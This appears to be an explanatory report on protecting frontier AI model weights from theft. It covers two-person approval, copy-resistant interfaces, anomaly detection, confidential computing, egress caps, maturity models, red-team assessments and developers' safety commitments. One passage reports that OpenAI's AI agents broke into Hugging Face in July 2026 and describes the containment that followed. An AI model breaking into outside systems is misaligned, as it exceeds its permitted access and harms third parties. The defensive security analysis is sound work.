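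RAND wanted staff to authenticate again for every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, had passed since they last did so. This limits what an intruder can do with a session left open at night. Repeated authentication is less useful against malicious software on an engineer's laptop while she is working, because the software can wait until she authenticates for her own purposes and then send its own request.

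### Permissions that expire

Least privilege is hard to maintain because people collect permissions over time. They change teams or finish a project, and nobody remembers to remove their old access. A company can avoid this by putting an end date on every permission. Access stops on that date, and anyone who still needs it has to explain why again.

RAND proposed that nobody have persistent access to the weights or to the code that protects them. It also advised security teams to review the permissions of devices, services and processes as well as those of people. The permissions of automated jobs are easy to neglect because no transfer or departure prompts a review, yet these jobs may have broader access than any employee.

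Setting an end date on access doesn't prevent misuse before that date. Two weeks is more than enough time to copy a model if the permission allows copying, so restricting what someone can do matters more than restricting how long they can do it. RAND therefore suggested that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 should be able to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them.

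### A second person's approval

Those 20 people could still do great harm, and multi-party authorisation makes it harder for any one of them to act alone. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model to a new cluster of machines. She submits a request, and the system holds it until a second authorised person checks exactly what the system is about to do and approves it.

The two-person rule has to cover software changes too, because someone who can rewrite the program that guards the weights can copy them without permission. RAND therefore wanted at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, and stressed that there must be no way around this. One person could bypass the second approval if the code system has a "force submit" option for emergencies, as many do, or if an administrator can edit the files directly.

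Requiring a second employee to approve changes stops a single disloyal employee, or an outsider who has taken over a single account. It doesn't stop two people who work together, or an attacker who controls two employees' laptops and uses one to propose a change and the other to approve it. To defend against states, RAND added a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights take effect, so that other staff have time to notice and object.

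*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, requires at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It also suggests enforcing two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone. This is stronger than approval software, which its own administrator might be able to override. The NIST control it builds on suggests rotating approval duty among staff to make collusion harder.

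Neither version of the two-person rule helps if the second person approves everything without reading it. That becomes more likely as requests increase, so a company should probably reserve the rule for a few important actions.

### Using weights without reading them

RAND proposed three kinds of copy-resistant interface that would let staff work with a model without being able to take it away.

One option is to allow access to the weights only through a short list of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a single function that accepts text and returns tokens is enough. RAND thought two more could support fine-tuning by trusted researchers. One runs the model forward on the researcher's input and returns the final layer's results. The other does the reverse calculation used in training, which takes an error at the output and computes the corresponding corrections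 at the input.

When reviewing a function, the security team has to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls, as well as what a single call returns. A researcher can extract the entire model through a function that returns one weight at a time by calling it often enough. RAND warned that some functions that never return a weight directly are also easy to abuse in this way.

RAND's second, more flexible option lets researchers upload any code to a secure server that holds the weights, and the server strictly limits how much data it sends back. RAND suggested keeping the total output each year below 1 percent of the size of the weights. Its example was an output channel limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, with a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher and no more than 50 accounts.

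These example figures don't fit together. A channel of 400 kilobytes an hour carries about 111 *bytes* a second, not the "about 100 bits per second" that RAND gives, and it would deliver only about 0.3 gigabytes a month. More importantly, 50 accounts that each used their full quota would take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. To stay within 1 percent, the company could give each of the 50 researchers only about 17 megabytes a month. It needs to set the total limit first and divide it among the accounts, because an attacker may control several of them.

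For work that needs even more freedom, RAND proposed an isolated room. Researchers there can run any code and see any output, but the computers have no network connection or working ports, and guards stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to memorise or write down much of a terabyte. The room costs more than the other options and is difficult to provide for many staff.

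All three would disrupt existing research. RAND noted that much popular software for debugging and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and so satisfies none of the three. Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights and require the company to test and sign all code before it runs there. Researchers who are used to running code, looking at the result and changing a line would have to work very differently.

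### Logs and alarms

A security team can't read every log entry, so it uses anomaly detection software, which learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something differs from it. For instance, a fine-tuning job might normally read the weights once and send out a few megabytes of results. If it reads them several times and keeps a connection open for hours, the software flags it and someone on the team investigates.

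RAND's list of warning signs includes sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections, and large amounts of model output that no human could read. RAND also advises companies to add up activity across all of a user's sessions, and across all users in a given period. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid notice by spreading the work over many small sessions or fake accounts.

Research produces a lot of unusual activity, most of it innocent. If a company records 10 million connections a day and its monitoring software wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff have 100 false alarms to check every day. For the best-protected systems, RAND proposed defining a small set of well-understood behaviours and treating everything else as suspicious. Staff would investigate each exception and either add it to the set or respond to it as a breach. This is practical for a weight store, which should do only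 a few things, but RAND doubted that a company could do it for all its systems.

Detection works poorly against a thief who behaves normally and takes small amounts over a long period. Intruders may also try to alter the logs. RAND proposed sending the logs over a one-way link to a separate network, so that someone who controls the monitored system can't edit them. It was less sure about decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when opened, because many of its experts thought decoys didn't work.

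### Vetting staff

Vetting is meant to keep people who might steal the weights from getting access to them. RAND called for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also wanted employees to know how to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. It cited a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. This supports having a reporting system, but in most cases nobody was known to have noticed anything.

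Under Thiergart and colleagues' scheme, a company sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For the two most sensitive levels, the company also interviews the candidate and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

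This interval is longer than RAND's six months, even though the draft is meant to stop much more capable attackers. The two may not be comparable, since the draft combines screening with continuous monitoring that intensifies at each level.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company vetting its staff can use only the sources that the law lets it see. They think adequate protection against the most capable states may require government help. They leave open how to screen staff in other countries to an equivalent standard, and whether companies can carry out the monitoring in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

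Even a thorough background check covers only a person's past, and someone who passes it may later fall into debt or receive a threat against their family. Thiergart and colleagues therefore regard two-person approval as particularly important, because it still works when vetting has failed.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps the weights hidden while the model is running by decrypting them only inside a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Ideally, this environment is inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the model's calculations.

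First, the company encrypts the weights file before it reaches the server, so the server's storage, operating system and administrators handle only encrypted data.

The next step is attestation. As the accelerator starts up, it takes fingerprints of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and then signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The company's key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match an approved version. The service doesn't need to trust anything the rest of the server reports, because only the chip could have produced the signature.

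If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key in a form that only that accelerator can open. If someone has altered the firmware, the fingerprints don't match and the service withholds the key.

The accelerator then blocks the rest of the server from the relevant part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues stress that the chip must cut off access before it decrypts anything, and must finish encrypting any results before it restores access. Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the chips must also check one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange.

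A dishonest administrator who controls the whole server would see only encrypted data going in and the permitted results coming out. RAND added that the protected environment should run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or their key. This condition is essential because attestation proves which software is running but not that it is safe, so an approved program with a flaw that leaks weights would still pass.

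The key service is another weak point, because anyone who controls it can decrypt the weights elsewhere. RAND wanted the key to be generated inside the protected environment and never leave it, which would mean no outside service holds it. The company would then presumably have to encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each environment. Who holds the keys matters even more when another organisation runs the machines.

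Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to isolate memory and check code by themselves. They found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor for both, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the accelerator's protection.

They also point out that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of dangers a product is supposed to withstand. The weights have to be unencrypted while the chip calculates with them, so the chip is a natural target for someone who can open the server and probe it. RAND made the same criticism of accelerators in 2024, and the gap remained two years later. Until vendors close it, companies need guards and locked rooms to protect the hardware.

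Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which they call a composition attack. Even if the chip checks that every small operation carries a valid signature, an attacker who controls the server could arrange approved operations in an order that leaks data. They describe two promising responses. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, leaves the main processor out of the trusted system and checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company can combine many operations into larger blocks and verify that no block leaks data, alone or together with others. This doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but it may be complicated to build.

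Someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass all these protections, so Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample before accepting a delivery. They also warn that hardware features take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. They hope AI companies can reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, but they aren't sure that suitable accelerators will exist by then. Developers have known about the problem since at least 2024, when OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* put trusted computing for accelerators first among six measures that still needed research and investment.

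### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is meant to make stealing the weights take too long to be worthwhile, even if an attacker gets past every other control.

The table gives illustrative times for a two-terabyte model. Compression shortens these times, so a cap needs a safety margin. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the weights are effectively a tenth of their nominal size.

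| Cap on outgoing data | Time for all 2 terabytes | Time for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 6 months |

Limiting outbound bandwidth gives defenders more time to stop a theft of the weights. At 1 gigabit a second, the theft could be over before anyone reads the alert. At 10 megabits a second, a competent security team has a reasonable chance of noticing and cutting the connection, though it has perhaps only two days to do so. At 100 kilobits a second, the model may well be out of date before the thief has all of it.

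RAND's stricter benchmarks call for a hardware limit on how fast data can be transferred, such as a cable that can't carry data faster than the limit. Thiergart and colleagues also favour hardware limits, because they work even if nobody detects the attack. The limit has to apply to all connections together, since a hundred connections at 100 kilobits a second carry as much as one at 10 megabits. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

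RAND suggested limiting outgoing data to a total of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it said the right figure needed more research. For a two-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second on average, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A storage system could probably work within this limit because it rarely needs to send weights outside the protected area.

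A system that serves customers could not operate under the 5 percent limit. If a popular service produces a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 megabytes of legitimate text every second, or two terabytes in about 5.8 days. That rate is more than 1,200 times what the limit would allow. Any cap high enough for this service to work would also let a thief who could replace the text with weights take the whole model within a week.

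A serving system needs protection that takes account of what data is leaving it. RAND proposed connecting the system to the outside world through simple, specialised hardware that can pass on requests and answers but can't run arbitrary code. The company can also reduce the amount of legitimate data that leaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, or sending out a summary of many results instead of the results themselves.

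Egress limits depend on the weights being much larger than the outputs, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. RAND made a similar point about model size. If developers later fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models, these limits may stop being practical.

### What developers have put in place

Some of these controls are already in use. In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, a tier of safeguards it had defined for its more capable models. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to model weights. Staff computers could run only approved programs, which makes it harder for an attacker to run malicious software on them.

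Anthropic also reported that it had introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. This shows that a company with a large commercial service can impose some limit, but not that the limit is tight. An egress control could be a cap of 1 gigabit a second or 100 kilobits a second, and the table shows how different these are. Anthropic reserved the right to change the measures, or to turn them off for a model that proved not to need them.

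OpenAI's 2024 post about its own research systems, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, described a rule that several people had to approve code before it entered the deployed version. According to Swipe Insight's summary of the post, *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, several people also had to approve each grant of access to the weights, and the network allowed traffic only to destinations that OpenAI had chosen in advance. Limiting destinations complements a speed limit. It stops a direct transfer to an attacker's server at any speed, but it doesn't slow down a transfer to an approved destination that the attacker has taken over.

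In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models, along with tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, wherever that work didn't meet the new requirements. The announcement is hard to compare with Anthropic's because "enhanced" could refer to almost any of the measures above.

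After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, and that it held back certain larger training runs until 28 August.

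Developers made these changes mainly because of what the models might do, so the delays don't directly show how much protecting weights from thieves would slow a company down. But isolation and network limits are much the same whether they contain a model or keep out an intruder, so a company that adds them in a hurry will probably face similar delays. All these accounts come from the developers, who chose what to disclose.

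### How few people, and how tight a limit?

Drawbacks like these led to two of the disputes among RAND's experts, over whether the number of people with access should be cut to the low tens and whether output should be limited.

The weights are more likely to be stolen when more people have access to them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting an attacker use their account. With 20 people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 2 percent. With 100 people it is nearly 10 percent, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent. A smaller group is also easier to vet and monitor.

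Limiting access to a small group can create a bottleneck. If only 20 people can do a certain job, some of them have to be available at night and during holidays, and they may start approving requests without reading them. A spy who learns their names also knows whom to approach.

The experts may have disagreed partly because "access" can mean different things. If it includes running experiments on a model, a company with hundreds of researchers can't limit access to the low tens of people without stopping most of its research. If it means the ability to copy the weights, RAND's limit of 20 people is close to what the stricter experts wanted.

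The disagreement about output limits also looks smaller once the type of system is specified. Supporters say the limits barely affect legitimate work, which is plausible for a storage system that sends out very little. For a busy commercial service, the arithmetic supports the critics. Research systems fall in between, because some experiments return a single score and others return gigabytes of data about the model's internal activity.

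RAND proposes copy-resistant interfaces to address the dispute over how many people should have access to weights. These interfaces would let hundreds of people run and fine-tune a model through reviewed functions, while only a few could copy it. They also help with output limits. For example, a researcher measuring a model's accuracy can have it calculated where the weights are stored and receive one number instead of downloading every answer.

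Access through an interface works less well for interpretability researchers, who often need to look at large amounts of a model's internal data without knowing in advance which parts matter. They may have to work in an isolated room instead. Engineers also have to build and maintain the interfaces, and anyone who can change that code without a second approval can give themselves a way to copy the weights. The company therefore still has to trust a small group of people, many of whom will now be these engineers.

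## How can an organisation tell how mature its security is?

Security specialists use a maturity model to grade how complete, repeatable and well managed an organisation's security practices are. They use a separate attacker-based scale, such as SL1 to SL5, to grade a system by which attackers it would stop. A company needs both because its staff may not keep access controls working, and a capable thief might get past the controls even if they do.

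### High on one scale, low on the other

A hypothetical company has a written procedure for everything, reviews permissions every quarter, trains all its staff and tracks overdue fixes on a dashboard. Most maturity models would rate it highly, but it would fall below SL3 because its procedures let 300 researchers read the weight files directly. Any of them could copy the model, and the company couldn't reliably stop an insider from doing so, however carefully it reviewed their permissions.

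The second is a small lab that keeps its only copy of a model on a machine with no network connection, in a locked room that nobody may enter alone. It has no written policies, no staff training and no plan for replacing the people who hold the keys, so its maturity is low. It would also fail RAND's SL3 benchmark, which lists dozens of other measures. Yet many attackers who could steal from the first company would be unable to steal this lab's model.

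The lab's protection may not last, because it depends on a few people's habits. If the lab hires 50 researchers, or one of the key holders leaves, somebody may well copy the model to a more convenient server. A maturity model can require someone to own the inventory of copies, update it on schedule and correct mistakes, which gives some evidence about whether the protection will survive such changes. To specify how strong the protection has to be, an organisation usually needs something like RAND's levels, each of which is defined by a type of attacker, though RAND concedes that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial.

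### The Cloud Security Alliance and SANS models

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, lists four maturity models for AI security from May and June 2026. The model with the most detailed public description is the *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, released on 19 May.

The Alliance's model divides an organisation's AI security programme into twelve categories in three domains. Most of them bear on weights only indirectly.

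| Domain | Categories | Parts that could help protect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation management; identity and access management; security monitoring | Registers of AI systems; rules on who and what may log in; activity logs |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data | Isolated networks for training and serving; checks that nobody has altered a model |
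| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response | Checks on suppliers; plans for responding to stolen data |

An organisation gets a level from 1 to 5 in each category. The levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient, and they follow the Capability Maturity Model, which was originally devised for software development. At Level 1, no AI-specific practices exist, so there is nothing to measure. From Level 2 upwards, each level of each category has one to three control objectives, for a total of 48 to 144. For instance, an organisation that reconciles three sources of information by hand can repeat a process (Level 2) but hasn't yet properly defined it (Level 3). At Level 5, the programme is fully automated and improves itself.

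To use the model, an organisation first reads it and roughly rates itself in every category, which the Alliance expects to take about 30 minutes. It then chooses a target level and date for each category, checks the control objectives in detail, ranks the gaps by risk and assigns people to close them. The Alliance suggests repeating the assessment every year. It advises most organisations against aiming for Level 5 in every category, and considers Levels 3 to 4 a reasonable target for many in the foundational and structural categories.

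The control objectives are indicators, so meeting one suggests but doesn't establish that an organisation is near a level. They are also the least tested part of the model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, the overall structure drew more than 600 comments in public review, but the objectives had not yet been publicly reviewed.

The maturity model includes little about keeping weights secret, because the Alliance designed it for organisations that use AI, most of which have no valuable weights of their own. Its model security category covers choosing and approving an AI model, keeping it at a fixed version, checking where it came from and monitoring how it behaves. These practices guard against using the wrong model or an altered one. A company that only buys access to other people's models could in principle reach Level 5 with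 no weights to protect.

The Alliance's companion catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, has more for a developer. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, 13 of them in a model security domain that explicitly covers weights (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The maturity model cites the matching entries in the catalogue, so a company can choose a target maturity level and then look up what it involves.

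SANS, a security training organisation, offers a simpler scale. Cochran's *AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* lists five levels: Unaware, Reactive, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. It deals mainly with employees adopting AI tools faster than their employer can write rules for them, and its public summary doesn't mention weights. Cochran, like the Alliance, holds that the right level depends on the organisation, including its industry and tolerance for risk. That approach suits a firm deciding how carefully to introduce a chatbot better than a developer whose stolen model could harm other people, which is why RAND preferred fixed levels.

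### The Zero Trust stages

RAND's benchmarks include one maturity model, CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). It was written for US federal agencies and describes four stages on the way to a "zero trust" network. Older networks tend to trust anyone already inside. Under zero trust, the organisation assumes that an intruder may already be inside, and checks the user, the device and the circumstances at each request for access.

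The model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. An organisation can advance at a different speed in each. At the Traditional stage, staff configure most things by hand and set permissions once, when they create an account. Automation begins at the Initial stage and is normal by the Advanced stage, where permissions also change as the risk changes. At the Optimal stage, systems grant each permission only when someone needs it and monitor continuously.

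RAND requires SL1 to meet at least the first of these four stages, SL2 the second, SL3 the third and SL4 the fourth. The table shows what this means for three functions from the data pillar.

| Stage | RAND level | Knowing what data exists | Controlling access | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | SL1 | Staff list some data by hand | Fixed permissions | Little data; improvised handling of keys |
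| Initial | SL2 | Partly automated; covers most data | Some automated least privilege | All data in transit, and stored data where feasible |
| Advanced | SL3 | Automated across the organisation | Depends on identity, device risk and type of data; expires where applicable | Stored and moving data as far as possible; regular changes of keys |
| Optimal | SL4 | Continuous; the system blocks suspected theft | Just enough access, just in time, under constant review | Also data in use, where appropriate |

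The Traditional stage is CISA's starting point, so it adds almost nothing to SL1. CISA's model has no fifth stage, so SL5 carries over the Optimal stage from SL4.

CISA wrote about data in general, and some of its advice doesn't suit weights. It has more mature agencies keep data in several redundant stores so that it is always available, whereas a company protecting weights wants as few copies as possible. It also has mature agencies let authorised users reach their applications over the open internet, because the checks no longer depend on where the user is. Under RAND's SL2, by contrast, staff can work with the weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it, and SL4 requires the weights to be physically isolated. CISA leaves room for exceptions with phrases like "where appropriate", so an assessor shouldn't mark a company down for keeping its weight store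 off the internet.

### An assessment, step by step

A developer that wants to know whether it meets SL3 for one of its models first has to decide the scope of the assessment, meaning which systems and routes of attack it will cover. If the assessors examine the servers that handle customer requests but not the research cluster, the developer learns nothing about the security of the copies its researchers use. At SL3, RAND also wants any supplier that could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the developer's own, so a contractor that stores backups belongs in the scope.

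The assessors next check the **inventory** by asking for the company's list of weight copies and then searching for copies themselves. If the list has six and the search finds eight, the company needs to secure the two unlisted copies and fix its process for recording them.

In the **gap analysis**, the assessors go through a benchmark and mark each measure as in place, partly in place or missing. RAND's SL3 benchmark is the natural choice. A shorter alternative is the list of 19 controls for weights in RAND's catalogue *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which has no levels. Counting the controls a company meets would be misleading, because five of the 19 involve encrypting the weights, so a company that encrypts well scores several times for it. The list doesn't require a second person's approval or a cap on outgoing data, so a company could meet all 19 controls and still lack two of the main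 defences against an insider.

A missing security measure isn't always a weakness. RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal in a slightly different way, and it meant its benchmarks to identify companies that *consistently* fall short. For each missing measure, assessors therefore have to ask which attack it would block and whether anything else blocks that attack.

The assessors then collect evidence that each control works. For multi-party authorisation, a policy document shows only that the company intended to have it. The system's settings show whether the rule is on, and the logs show whether two different people approved each action over the past six months. The assessors should also try to bypass the rule, for example by submitting a change as an administrator. Software can check every log entry, so there is little reason to check only a sample. If 2 percent of approvals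 bypassed the rule, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 60 percent of the time.

A **penetration test** goes further, with skilled testers looking for flaws in an agreed system and exploiting them to see how far they get. From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for an accredited outside organisation to carry out a penetration test before a company considers its system secure. At SL3, testing becomes continuous and includes attempts to get into the buildings.

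In **red-teaming**, testers imitate an attacker trying to steal the weights. A penetration tester might report 40 flaws in a login system, whereas a red team looks for any combination of flaws, people and doors that leads to the files. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login so that it can test what an insider could do. The extra information partly makes up for the team's limited time, since a test may last only weeks while a real attacker can spend years studying a company.

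The team also tests each independent layer of security as if all the others had already failed. Otherwise, a strong outer layer could hide that the layers behind it don't work. RAND counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

At SL4, testers start at the server that stores the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. Inside the protected area, the company also runs software that constantly tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, which some specialists call blue-dye testing. If a technician connects the wrong cable, the software can reveal the mistake before an attacker finds it.

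These tests don't have to put the real weights at risk, because the team can try to steal a file of random numbers with the same size and protection. The team should record whether the file gets out and how long staff take to notice and respond. If the egress limit gives staff two days to stop a theft and nobody cuts the connection until the fourth day, the company has failed the test, even if the alarm went off within an hour.

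Finally, the assessors report their findings, and the company gives each one an owner and a deadline. A flaw on a complete route to the weights should be fixed before one that looks worse but isn't part of such a route. After each repair, the team repeats the original attack and tries variations on it, because a repair may block only the exact method in the report. The result applies to the system as it was when it was tested. A new data centre or a change to the software that serves the model is a good reason to test again before the annual review.

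### Who does the assessing

RAND's levels have no official assessor or certificate, so a company that wants an SL3 rating has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

An **internal team** knows the systems best and can test them all year. RAND's SL1 benchmark requires only an internal review, at least once a year. But the security team at that level may be one person, who would be reviewing their own work. Larger teams can separate the people who build defences from those who attack them. RAND suggests at least two dozen security staff at SL3, or 5 percent of the workforce if that is more, and about 100 at SL4. Even then, the testers share their colleagues' assumptions, and they may hesitate to report that a project an executive favours is unsafe.

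A **hired firm** has seen other companies' mistakes. At SL3, RAND wants people with the skills of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days. At SL4, the firm also needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. However, the client pays the firm and usually sets the scope, so the firm may never see the research cluster that holds a forgotten copy of the weights. Giving the firm more access helps it find flaws but also makes it a target, because an attacker could use its report to steal from the client.

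RAND allows the SL3 red team any access that helps it test another part of the system. At SL4, it bars third parties from ever entering the protected area that holds the weights, but it also requires someone to begin an attempted theft from inside that area. RAND doesn't specify who. The simplest solution is probably for the company's own staff to run that test, while an outside firm attacks everything around the protected area or works on a replica that contains random numbers instead of the weights.

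A **government** agency may know about state attack methods that no private firm has seen and that a private red team can't easily imitate. But an agency sees a company's systems only if the company agrees or the law requires it, and it may be unable to explain a finding without revealing a secret source. It may also have a conflict of interest, since its government might want to keep a flaw secret for its own spies to use. RAND didn't require government accreditation even at SL5, but it advised companies to consult government bodies about protecting top-secret material.

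These limits differ enough that a company aiming for SL4 or above would do best to use all three. An internal team can test every week, an outside firm can question its assumptions, and an agency can warn both about methods they would not have tried.

### Why an average hides the weakest route

Executives often want a single number for security maturity. In a hypothetical example, assessors rate a company in each of RAND's nine categories of attack. It gets SL3 in eight categories and SL1 in the ninth, which covers bypassing the main security system, because the assessors found a backup of the weights on an old, unmonitored server. The average is (8 × 3 + 1) ÷ 9, or about 2.8, which rounds to SL3.

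But a thief doesn't have to attack all nine categories. If the old server holds a complete copy and the key to decrypt it, the company's real level is SL1, despite the good work in the other eight.

Managing by the average would also lead the company to spend its money badly. If it raises the eight strong categories to SL4, at great expense, and leaves the backup alone, the average rises to about 3.7, but the weights are as easy to steal as before. If it instead deletes the backup, which brings the ninth category up to SL3, the average rises only to 3.0, but the thief loses the easy route.

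Taking the lowest rating is safer than taking the average but can be too pessimistic. If the backup were encrypted and its key were in a well-protected store, the old server would not be a complete route to the weights. An assessor can avoid this problem by reporting all nine ratings and describing the easiest complete route. Averaging does less harm in a maturity model, which nobody should read as a prediction about theft. The Cloud Security Alliance expects different parts of a programme to be at different levels.

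### Why one attempt is the wrong unit

A single rating can also mislead because it doesn't account for how often attackers try. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that the defence holds through 20 independent attempts is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 percent. That chance first exceeds 50 percent at the 14th attempt.

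| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 2.5% | 40% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.26% | 5% |

To bring the total risk over 20 attempts down to 5 percent, the company has to cut each attempt's chance of success to about one in 390. Twenty attempts is plausible because RAND's OC4 class includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year, although they spread these over many targets.

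Real attempts are rarely independent. If 20 attackers all try the same old flaw and the company has fixed it, they all fail, and the true risk is lower than 64 percent. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time.

### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics of maturity models complain that companies learn to produce documents instead of security. The Cloud Security Alliance's indicators are open to this problem. The Alliance chose them because mature organisations tend to meet them, but a company that sets out to meet them can buy a dashboard without acquiring the habits that make it useful. The Alliance also lets organisations replace an objective with one of their own that represents the same level, and a company that assesses itself could pick an easier one. People who sell assessments also have a financial interest in maturity models. Cycode quotes the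 commentator Rock Lambros as "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment", though Cycode itself thinks the good models are useful.

Checklists are still good at finding mundane omissions, which do cause breaches. A complete list of devices and overdue updates could have revealed the old flaw behind the LastPass breach. Assessors can also prefer evidence that is hard to fake. At SL3, RAND wants companies to enforce rules with software wherever they can, instead of relying on staff to remember them. It cites the millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that people sent to Mali's .ml domain by mistake. An assessor can check in a minute whether the mail system blocks such emails, which is better evidence than a training certificate showing that an employee once heard about the mistake.

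The complaint is persuasive against a score that a company gives itself based on its documents, but much weaker against an assessment that also uses settings, complete logs and live attacks.

### What a passed test can show

A red team that fails to take the weights may have missed a route that a better team would find. Even if each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, a company would pass 20 independent tests in a row 36 percent of the time. It would need 59 failed attacks in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true chance was below 5 percent, and 299 to show with the same confidence that it was below 1 percent. No company can afford that many serious red-team exercises, and even 299 failures by one team would reveal little about whether a state with better tools could take the weights.

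A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because testers who steal the weights even once have proved that a route exists. This is the main practical reason to keep testing. Automated checks can run thousands of times at little cost, but they cover only the routes their designers thought of. Testing each layer separately also produces many more results than a yearly simulated attack on the whole system.

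At SL5, RAND adds formal verification of the most critical hardware, which means proving mathematically that a component does what its specification requires. Unlike tests, the proof covers every possible input. But it applies only to that component and depends on the specification being right, so it can't rule out a bribed guard or a second copy of the weights somewhere else.

A company that has passed a security test can make the result useful to others by saying who tried to steal the weights, what access they had, how long they spent and which systems they targeted. For example, a customer or regulator can evaluate the claim that "an outside team with our source code and an employee's login spent ten weeks trying to take the weights and failed". If the company reports only that it "passed an independent assessment", they can't tell whether anyone tried to steal the weights.

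## What have developers promised, what does the law require, and where do they stand?

Few outsiders see the results of a developer's security tests, so customers and governments mostly have to judge its security from its public promises, its own reports and occasional leaks.

Developers' main promises are in frontier safety frameworks, in which a company explains which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). To be useful for protecting model weights, a framework has to identify which abilities call for stronger security and which attackers that security is and isn't meant to stop.

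### What Anthropic promises and what it only recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the parts of version 3.4, effective from 8 July, that most directly concern model weights.

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
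|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers; central logs of critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

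In the first row, Anthropic's plan goes further than what the company recommends, because ASL-3 is meant to stop organised criminals as well as opportunists. In the other two rows, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. For example, it thinks a model able to replace rare weapons experts would probably require SL4, but it commits only to ASL-3 or better for such a model. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

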